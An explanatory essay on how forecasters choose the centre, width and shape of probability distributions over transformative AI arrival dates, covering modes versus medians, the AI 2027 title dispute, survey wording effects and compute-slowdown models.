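# Choosing the width and centre of probability distributions over transformative AI arrival dates

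## What does a probability distribution over arrival dates say?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world enough to begin a new era, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Many forecasts concern a related idea, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Arrival dates matter for planning because a safety technique or a law does most good if it is ready beforehand. Nobody knows when either kind of AI will arrive, so careful forecasters spread their probability over many possible dates. People in the field call such a forecast an "AI timeline". Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over arrival dates, or arrival distribution for short.

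A forecaster has to choose the distribution's centre and width, and both affect plans. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 could start an eight-year project today and expect to finish it first. If their forecast still centred on 2035 but ran from next year to the end of the century, they would have to allow for AI arriving before the project was half finished.

### Reading a single forecast

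Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might overtake people. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Kokotajlo's distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The chance reaches 50% in 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

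This forecast can be drawn as a curve with dates along the bottom. The height of the curve at any date is the probability density, meaning the probability per unit of time around that date. The area under the curve between two dates is the chance of arrival between them. The mode is the date where the curve is highest, here 2028. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. Kokotajlo's cumulative probability reaches 28% in January 2029, and at least 10 points of that fall before the end of 2027, so 2028 can have at most about 18%.

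Adding up the area from today onwards gives the cumulative curve, which shows the chance of arrival by each date. A percentile is the date at which this curve reaches a given percentage. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is 2027, his median (the 50th percentile) is 2030, and his 90th percentile is after 2050. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is the 80% interval, the usual measure of width. The forecaster sees a 20% chance that the arrival date falls outside it.

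The interval extends about three years before the median and more than twenty years after it. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning it has a long tail of late dates, because transformative AI cannot arrive before today but could take many decades.

The hazard rate is the probability of arrival in the next short period, given that the milestone has not come yet. If f(t) is the density at time t and F(t) the cumulative probability, the hazard is f(t) / (1 − F(t)). Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which lets us roughly calculate its hazard rate. The first column of percentages below gives Ord's figures, and the others are calculated from them. The yearly rates assume an even hazard within each period.

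| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Total by its end | Chance if AI has not arrived before it | Same chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 100% | | |

The 49% is 35 points divided by the 72 that remain in January 2029. Density and hazard can move in opposite directions. Kokotajlo's density is past its peak by 2029, but the yearly hazard is higher in the next term than in the present one because less probability remains to divide by. After 2033 the hazard falls too, which produces a long tail.

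In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, gives a reason to expect such a fall. He expects growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow considerably in the 2030s. If AGI has not arrived by then, each further year brings less new input than the years before it. He says his forecast would be significantly earlier if growth stayed steady.

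### What a single number leaves out

"2028", "2030" and "between 1 and 25 years" are all fair descriptions of Kokotajlo's forecast, and each of them misleads.

Someone who hears "2028" will probably take it for the expected date, but Kokotajlo thinks there is a 73% chance that the milestone comes later. "2030" is better because it is the median, but Ord points out that almost everyone would understand "4 years" as roughly three to five. They would miss the 10% chance of arrival within a year and the 10% chance that it takes more than 25. "Between 1 and 25 years" includes the wider range of dates but doesn't show that the probability is concentrated in the early years. Someone who spread the probability evenly over that range would put the median around 2039, nine years too late.

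Ord imagines a policy maker who sees the whole curve and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, but grants that "no idea" understates the information in the curve. It understates it by a lot, because a 63% chance by January 2033 is a strong claim that plenty of informed people would reject. For someone deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival, the 28% chance for the current presidential term is more useful than any of the three summaries.

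People with the same forecast can also seem to disagree when each gives a single number. One might say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Ord observes that both statements can be true of one distribution, and he suspects that a substantial part of the public disagreement is of this kind.

The mean, or probability-weighted average, doesn't work if a forecaster allows some chance that AGI never comes, perhaps because of an unrelated catastrophe or a permanent ban. Koby Lewis points out in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (April 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that even a 1% chance of "never" puts an infinite waiting time into the average, so the mean is infinite or undefined. Lewis thinks "a two-year timeline" could reasonably refer to either the median or the mean over only the cases in which AGI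 arrives. He guesses that most people intend the median, because the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and a large survey of AI researchers all use medians or other percentiles. One reader who replied to the post usually thinks in modes instead, which gives an earlier date for the same beliefs.

The mean is a poor summary even when the distribution puts no probability on "never", because it depends heavily on the latest dates, which forecasters know least about. With each of the first three periods in the table placed at its midpoint, the mean wait is about 8 years if the last 24% has an average wait of 20 years, and nearly 18 years if that average is 60. The median is the same in both cases.

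A forecast that includes some probability of "never" still has a median date, as long as that probability is less than half. The forecaster has to state whether the median includes "never". If someone puts 20% on "never" and quotes a median for only the cases in which AGI arrives, the overall chance of AGI by that date is 40%. Lewis suggests stating any sizeable probability of "never" next to the timeline, which removes the ambiguity.

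### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

The confusion between mode and median had public consequences when the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and within about a year reach superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting AI 2027 in early 2024. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that redating the story would have taken a lot of work, and that the whole team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it. The year in the title was therefore near the team's mode but earlier than both medians.

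Many readers took it for a firm prediction. In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project had released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his date. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors it found in that coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output when every parameter takes its median value. Several treated a date on the project's website as Kokotajlo's when it came from Lifland's parameters.

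Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of between two and three years. Comparing his old mode of 2027 with the new median makes the shift look like nearly four years. By Lifland's account, his mode moved only to around 2028 or 2029. The forecasters accept some of the blame, since they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They wrote to the publications, but according to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

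Some press coverage kept the qualifier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the team "named 2027" for fully autonomous coding, and adds that they called this a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. "Most likely" accurately describes a mode, but few newspaper readers would guess that the most likely year can still have a low probability.

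Critics on forecasting forums think that a scenario from authors with medians of 2028 and 2031 should have been set in 2029 or 2030, and that presenting the mode, 2027, was a little disingenuous. They also fear that if 2027 passes without the predicted events, the public will conclude that the authors are always wrong and forget the warning. Ord expects some of this to happen. In his experience, most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't occurred.

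Defenders reply that a scenario can legitimately be set in any year from roughly the 15th to the 85th percentile if its authors disclose their real forecasts, as these authors did in a footnote. They add that a detailed story naturally places events earlier than its writers expect them, because it leaves out delays that nobody can specify in advance. Similarly, someone who lists the steps of a project may count four months of work but expect to need six, because something unforeseen will go wrong. Others argue that people should warn loudly about a serious danger well before its probability reaches 50%.

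The defence of the setting is sound, but it does not justify the title. A footnote can only inform people who open the document, and far more people saw only the title. Lifland says the title helped draw more attention to the date than the team had anticipated. He still thinks the effect was good overall, because many readers came to take an early arrival seriously. Kokotajlo has said that, in hindsight, another candidate, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

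### Arrival of what?

A distribution is only as clear as the event it describes. Ord offers three examples of the threshold he has in mind: AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could come years apart. A company might have an AI capable of taking over before any customer has used it. Mass unemployment depends on how quickly employers adopt AI and what the law permits, and nobody can be sure it is permanent until years later. Technological progress might not double in speed until new laboratories and factories are built.

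Readers put this objection to Ord, and he accepts that his milestones are vague and could be reached at different times. He argues, though, that a precise milestone replaces this problem with others. "AI can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs" is easier to check, but the answer may depend on the last few jobs, which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. A planner would then need another forecast to link that date to the one that matters, such as the deadline for making AI safe. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is a useful landmark for hikers in the valley, but once they are in the mist they can't agree on where it begins.

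That is a good reason to keep a vague milestone for planning, but it doesn't justify using probabilities for one milestone as if they were for another. Ord does this when he presents the split by presidential term as Kokotajlo's chances of transformative AI. Kokotajlo's forecast is of when AI will reach a certain level of ability. If the upheaval follows some years after that, his distribution for the upheaval should be later than the one in the table.

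Lifland's median arrival date varies by about four years depending on the event. In the interview he gave about 2032 for an Automated Coder, 2035 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and 2036 for superintelligence. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that the leading company would be less willing to give up than its human software engineers. It also reports that the group's timelines have since become slightly shorter.

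Subtracting one of these medians from another gives the wrong median for the time between the two events. Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder and for expert-level AI are three years apart, yet his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years. Right skew causes the discrepancy. Suppose that each of two stages takes 1 year with 60% probability and 10 years with 40%, independently of the other. The median length of each stage is 1 year, but both stages are short only 36% of the time. Because a delay in either stage makes the total at least 11 years, the median for the pair is 11 years, not the 2 years given by adding the medians.

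### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters get their distributions from two kinds of reasoning. With an inside view, they model how transformative AI would come about, including how fast computing power grows, how much AI speeds up AI research, and which abilities are still missing. With an outside view, they set those details aside and look at how similar cases turned out, such as how long other ambitious technologies took. The past cases a forecaster counts as similar are called the reference class. For the project above, adding up the steps to get four months is an inside view, and looking at how long such projects usually take is an outside view.

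Published forecasts often combine a model's output with the forecaster's judgement about what the model leaves out. In January 2026 Lifland set his Automated Coder median about a year and a half later than his model's output. He set his median for expert-level AI a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model omits the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. This second adjustment is an inside view, since it is based on the mechanism rather than on past cases. The AI Futures Project publishes the raw output and the adjusted forecast separately, so readers can see how much judgement changed the date.

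## How wide are the distributions that forecasters state?

Many forecasters publish only a median, but a few give enough percentiles to show how wide their distributions are. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gave the same three percentiles for transformative AI, here meaning AI powerful enough to take over the world and doubling the rate of progress.

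Other forecasters state quartiles, the dates by which they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival. Scott Alexander gives quartiles for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The website Metaculus publishes quartiles of its users' pooled forecasts for Anthony's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which about 1,800 people had answered by October 2025.

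The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

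The forecasters gave the dates below. The waiting times and ratios are calculated from those dates, with each waiting time measured from the date of the forecast. Alexander's post is undated, so his waiting times are measured from 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Lower | Median | Upper | Waits in years | Upper wait ÷ lower wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | November 2027 | April 2030 (90%) | 0.4, 1.3, 3.7 | 9 |
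| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 (10%) | January 2029 | January 2050 (90%) | 0.4, 2.4, 23 | 56 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 (10%) | January 2030 | October 2070 (90%) | 0.8, 3.4, 44 | 53 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 (10%) | 2030 | After 2050 (90%) | 1, 4, over 25 | Over 25 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 (10%) | 2038 | About 2126 (90%) | 3, 12, 100 | 33 |
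| Alexander | Undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) | 1, 8, 19 | 19 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | First general AI system | October 2028 (25%) | June 2033 | June 2045 (75%) | 3.0, 7.6, 19.6 | 6.6 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) | 13, 24, 39 | 3 |

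The dates in the AI Futures rows are probably already later than the group would now give. Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI predates Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved the medians for that milestone about a year and a half earlier. The group published another update in November 2026, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

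The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks this goes a little too far. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming no one deliberately slows development.

### Comparing widths by ratio

Forecasts with later centres usually have wider spreads in years. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder is just over three years wide, while Ord's for transformative AI is 97 years wide. This difference mostly reflects Ord's expectation of a longer wait.

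Measuring width as the ratio of an interval's ends removes much of this effect. Ord compares three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace people in 99% of remote jobs, made by Kokotajlo and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. He notes that their curves have the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently". Stretching a curve multiplies every waiting time by the same number, so the interval gets wider in years but the ratio of its ends stays the same.

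By this measure Ord's distribution is not unusually wide. His ratio of 33 is lower than Lifland's 53 and Halstead's 56, even though their median waits are only two to three and a half years. Kokotajlo's ratio is much lower, at 9. He gives a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, three months after Lifland's median. Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo work together and published these forecasts on the same day, using a shared model, so forecasters with access to the same evidence can still disagree about how wide a distribution should be.

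Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a narrower range. Ord quotes him as writing in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". That leaves very little probability for waits of more than six years. By contrast, every estimate in a 2023 summary by Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

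The ratio is less reliable when the lower percentile is close to the present. Alexander's ratio of 19 depends heavily on what "by 2027" means, and it falls to 13 if the waits are counted from the middle of 2026 to the end of each named year, which makes them 1.5 and 19.5 years. The upper half of his distribution is less sensitive to this choice. His upper quartile is about 2.4 times the median wait, compared with 2.6 for Metaculus. Alexander and the Metaculus crowd have roughly the same relative spread of late dates, and his ratio is larger because he gives very early arrival a greater chance.

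Quartiles enclose only the middle half of a distribution, so the ratio between them is smaller than the ratio between the ends of an 80% interval. Converting one ratio into the other requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the Metaculus ratio of 6.6 corresponds to about 37 for the 80% interval, close to Ord's. LEAP's ratio of 3 corresponds to about 8, close to Kokotajlo's for the Automated Coder. These last two relative widths are similar even though the LEAP experts' median wait is 24 years and Kokotajlo's is 15 months.

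The LEAP figures look narrow partly because they leave out the cases in which agreement on AGI doesn't come before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that agreement comes before then. Multiplying the quartile probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between the stated dates, the overall median is around 2057 and the upper quartile around 2090. This calculation is rough, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but it suggests that the condition moves the experts' median about seven years earlier.

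### Which rows describe the same event?

Only the three Automated Coder rows share a milestone. The forecasters in those rows also all assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Allowing for delays from regulation or a voluntary pause would make all three distributions later, and probably wider.

Sentinel, a forecasting team, attaches a similar condition to its estimate for superintelligence, which runs from 2028 to 2050 with a median of 2039. It doesn't state which percentiles the two ends represent, and an 80% interval with those ends would be a very different forecast from a 50% interval. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), a post that charts many people's forecasts together, relies on its author's guesses to convert several published ranges with the same problem into 80% intervals.

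Alexander, Metaculus and LEAP all forecast AGI but define it differently. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too loose because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. Alexander's milestone doesn't require robotics and concerns what AI could do rather than what employers use it for. He gives a median of ten years between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

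LEAP's question also depends on a majority of panellists agreeing that AGI exists, which might happen years after the first such system appears. An earlier LEAP question caused worse confusion. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The institute then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, although it was the average forecast of the share of panellists who would choose "rapid".

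*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the share of the panel a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" is different from the probability the forecaster gives to rapid progress. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" might think rapid progress itself almost impossible. The institute corrected its report and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids the error by asking for the probability that more than half will agree.

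The choice of forecasters matters even when they use the same definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance by October 2028. Much of that gap could be due to timing, since the superforecasters answered before the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours also suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

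### Two formats, two medians

The best evidence on how wording affects these forecasts comes from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. All the respondents had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals.

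The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent received one of two formats at random:

- The fixed-probabilities format asked for the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.
- The fixed-years format asked for the chance of arrival within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

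The median wait was 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format, though a person with a settled distribution would give the same curve in both. The fixed-years format also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The team assigned formats at random, so differences between the two groups of researchers are unlikely to explain the gap. Many respondents probably had no precise distribution in mind and constructed one from the numbers in the question.

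The difference is as large as some disagreements between named forecasters. Ord's median wait is 12 years and the LEAP experts' is 24, also a factor of two. Small differences between medians from separate surveys deserve little weight, though wording may not explain the disagreement between Ord and the LEAP experts.

The published forecast combines both formats and gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a later comparison of forecasts, lists the survey's median as 2040, seven years earlier than the combined median. The 2040 date matches the 17-year answer from the fixed-probabilities format alone.

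### Tasks and occupations

Another change of wording had a much larger effect. Grace's team also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the two answers nearly contradict each other if taken literally.

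Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest job first could easily make people more cautious about all jobs, but this is a guess because the team did not test it separately.

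Adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as ability.

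The fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, found the same pattern. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the medians were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, still 56 years apart. The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

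### From three answers to a whole curve

Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gave only three points, so the team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averaged the resulting curves. A gamma distribution describes positive quantities such as waiting times, with one parameter for shape and another for scale. It can match many right-skewed forecasts, but it can't assign any probability to the event never happening, because its cumulative probability always approaches 100%.

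Three answers can leave the later part of a forecaster's distribution almost undetermined. Suppose someone in the fixed-years format answers 10% within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 41% within 50. A gamma distribution fits these answers almost exactly, with a median wait of 66 years and a 90th percentile of about 220. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, comes within about a percentage point of all three answers and has a median of 71 years, but its 90th percentile is about 500. The respondent gave no probabilities for dates beyond 50 years, so the gap of about 280 years between the two 90th percentiles comes from the choice of curve.

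Readers can also mistake the survey's confidence band for the width of the forecast. In the published chart, the 95% band around the average curve is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that the larger sample let them estimate average opinion more precisely, even though the respondents' forecasts had not converged.

Software for drawing forecasts can distort them too, as Matthew Barnett found when he published a distribution for transformative AI in 2023. He thought arrival before 2027 very unlikely, but expected the probability to rise steeply after 2026. The sliders on Metaculus made this sudden rise hard to draw. His first version kept the early probability low, but left too little for 2027 to 2035. His later version gave those years enough probability, but put more before 2027 than he considered realistic.

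Barnett said that the edit mostly reflected a better compromise with the tool. He had also become slightly more doubtful that transformative AI would arrive this century and slightly more confident that computing hardware would expand rapidly in the 2020s. Without his note, readers comparing the two curves could not have told how much of the difference came from a change in his beliefs and how much from a change in how he set the sliders.

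## Which shape should the distribution have?

Stated distributions differ greatly in centre and width but have similar shapes. They rise quickly from today, peak within a few years and then decline slowly over decades. In his Forethought essay, Ord says everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape.

The long tail has two causes. Arrival cannot lie in the past, and the wait is a distance divided by a speed, with forecasters unsure of both. Suppose AI needs 12 more doublings of some ability, and progress might run at one, two or three doublings a year. The wait is then 12, 6 or 4 years. Compared with the middle case, one fewer doubling a year adds six years, but one more saves only two. If the distance could also range from 6 to 24 doublings, the wait could be anywhere from 2 to 24 years.

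### Families and the processes behind them

Forecasters usually turn such beliefs into a full curve by picking a family of distributions, which is a formula with one or two adjustable numbers. Each family suits a different account of how the event comes about. In the table, t is the number of years from now, Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and the other letters are the adjustable numbers.

| Family | Chance of arrival by time t | Process it describes | Hazard rate |
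|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−λt) | One event, equally likely at any moment | Constant at λ |
| Erlang | 1 − e^(−λt) × (1 + λt + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!) | k such events, one after another | Rises from zero towards λ if k > 1 |
| Weibull | 1 − e^(−(t/s)^k) | The first success among many separate attempts | Rises if k > 1, falls if k < 1 |
| Log-normal | Φ(ln(t/m)/σ) | Many uncertain factors multiplied together | Rises, then falls slowly towards zero |
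| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (m/t)^b) | Odds of arrival that grow as a power of time | Rises, then falls, if b > 1 |
| Fréchet | e^(−(s/t)^a) | The slowest of many parallel tasks, some of which may take extremely long | Rises, then falls |

The gamma distribution, which AI Impacts fitted to its survey answers, extends the Erlang to values of k that are not whole numbers.

The exponential and Erlang families are too narrow for many published forecasts. The 90th percentile is 33 times the 10th in Ord's forecast and 53 times in Lifland's, but it is always about 22 times the 10th in an exponential. The ratio is about 5 for an Erlang with three steps and about 2 with ten, because quick steps tend to offset slow ones. Sequential steps can produce a distribution as wide as Ord's or Lifland's only if the forecaster is unsure how many steps remain or how long each one takes on average.

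Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a model of this kind. He thinks AGI still requires an unknown number of major ideas, many of which have to come in order. He would start with a weighted average of Erlang distributions with different shapes, then stretch it to allow for changes in the number of people doing original research.

For example, a mixture that gives equal weight to one, three and ten missing ideas, each taking five years on average, has a 10th percentile of 1.7 years, a median of about 14 and a 90th percentile of 57. The ratio of its 90th to its 10th percentile is 33, the same as Ord's, even though none of its three components has a ratio above 22. The hazard is constant or rising within each component, but in the mixture it eventually falls for a while, because a long wait makes it more likely that many ideas were missing from the start.

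None of these families allows for the possibility that AGI never comes. A forecaster can add it by multiplying the cumulative curve by the probability that AGI comes at all. If a log-normal has a median of 8 years and a 25th percentile of 4, adding a 20% chance of "never" moves the overall median to about 11 years. The distribution then has no finite 90th percentile, because the curve levels off at 80%. For anyone who gives "never" more than a 10% chance, the 10th-to-90th percentile interval has no finite upper end.

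Some forecasting tools don't separate late arrival from no arrival. The one used in LessWrong's *Forecasting Thread* on AI timelines counted "never" as part of the probability after 2100, so a reader could not tell whether a forecaster expected transformative AI very late or doubted it would ever arrive.

### The same early beliefs with different tails

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance of arrival within 4 years and a 50% chance within 8. These two probabilities determine a curve in any family with two parameters. The results below are calculated from the formulas.

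| Family | Chance in the first year | 90th percentile | Chance of a wait over 50 years | Yearly hazard at 8 years | Yearly hazard at 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3%, plus 9% in the past | 16 years | Almost zero | 13% | 66% |
| Weibull | 5% | 21 years | 0.1% | 11% | 16% |
| Gamma | 4% | 22 years | 0.3% | 11% | 13% |
| Log-normal | 2% | 30 years | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Log-logistic | 4% | 32 years | 5% | 10% | 5% |
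| Fréchet | 0.4% | 53 years | 10% | 9% | 3% |

The normal curve is wrong because it puts 9% of the probability before today. The other five distributions fit the forecaster's stated beliefs exactly and have similar hazards at eight years, between 9% and 11%, but their 90th percentiles range from 21 to 53 years.

The log-logistic shows most simply where a 90th percentile comes from. The odds of arrival are 1 to 3 at four years and 1 to 1 at eight, so they triple when the time doubles. If they keep tripling with each doubling, they reach 3 to 1 at 16 years and 9 to 1, or 90%, at 32. The assumption that they keep tripling comes from the formula, since the forecaster never stated it.

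Someone who has views only about the coming decade should not treat a fitted 90th percentile as a finding. It is better to ask how likely AGI would be in, say, the 2050s if it had not arrived by then, and to choose a family whose hazard rate matches the answer. A Weibull suits someone who expects the chance per year to keep rising. Someone who would take a long wait as a sign of a deep obstacle needs a log-normal or a distribution with a heavier tail.

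Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI*, disagreed about which family to use. One called the log-normal a good first guess but thought both its tails were too thin, and listed the Erlang, Fréchet and log-logistic as alternatives. With the beliefs in the table, only the log-logistic has two thicker tails than the log-normal. The gamma, which includes the Erlang as a special case, doubles the log-normal's chance of arrival in the first year but nearly eliminates waits of over 50 years. The Fréchet has a thinner early tail and a thicker late one.

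The same participant guessed that a careful forecast built from hardware, economics and algorithms would beat these simple formulas by only one or two bits of log score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, and each extra bit means that probability doubled. The careful forecast would therefore give the true date two to four times as much probability as the formulas, which seems well worth having.

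Another participant wanted a much narrower curve, with 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. They argued that the danger is proportional to the available computing power, which grows exponentially, so the cumulative chance approaches certainty soon after it reaches 50%. This follows if the constant of proportionality is known. If computing power triples every year, the cumulative chance rises from 10% to 90% in about three years.

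But this participant also called the constant unknown, which makes the distribution much wider. Each factor of ten in the constant moves the curve by about two years, so someone unsure of it by a factor of a million has to spread the date over roughly thirteen years. Another participant objected that the growth rate is also uncertain and that 99% by 2040 was far too confident given how little anyone knows about AGI.

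### A coming slowdown in inputs

Computing power cannot keep tripling every year for long, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, like Lifland, expects the hazard to drop when that growth slows. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he calls AGI timelines "very lognormal" and sums up his view as "this decade or bust", where "bust" means a lower chance per year. The computing power that companies use to train their best models has been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thinks limits on chips, electricity and share of GDP will end that by about 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where he expects researchers to have already made the easy discoveries.

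Patel gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. After that, he expects the chance of it arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, to be low, so the other half of his probability must be spread over a very long tail. If that chance were a steady 5% a year, his 90th percentile would be about 2063.

Benjamin Todd estimates the limits in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026. AI chips already use around half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories and their lithography machines, which only one company, ASML, makes. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year, whereas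 it now triples each year.

He estimates that two years' worth of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if growth in the number of researchers also slowed. He concludes that if AI able to contribute to AI research hasn't arrived before 2028–2032, the chance of it arriving in any given year after that is substantially lower.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a similar result for an AI model's time horizon. This is the length of task the AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. When growth in compute halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency halves too, and so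 does growth in the time horizon.

AI first completes month-long tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033 in a forecast that uses OpenAI's own spending projections, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. The delay is seven years for an 80% success rate. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower pace.

The evidence for the model is modest. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. They do not regard this as decisive. Their dates also start from a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, while 80,000 Hours puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months. On the faster trend, AI reaches month-long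 tasks sooner, so a slowdown after 2028 would delay them less. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone.

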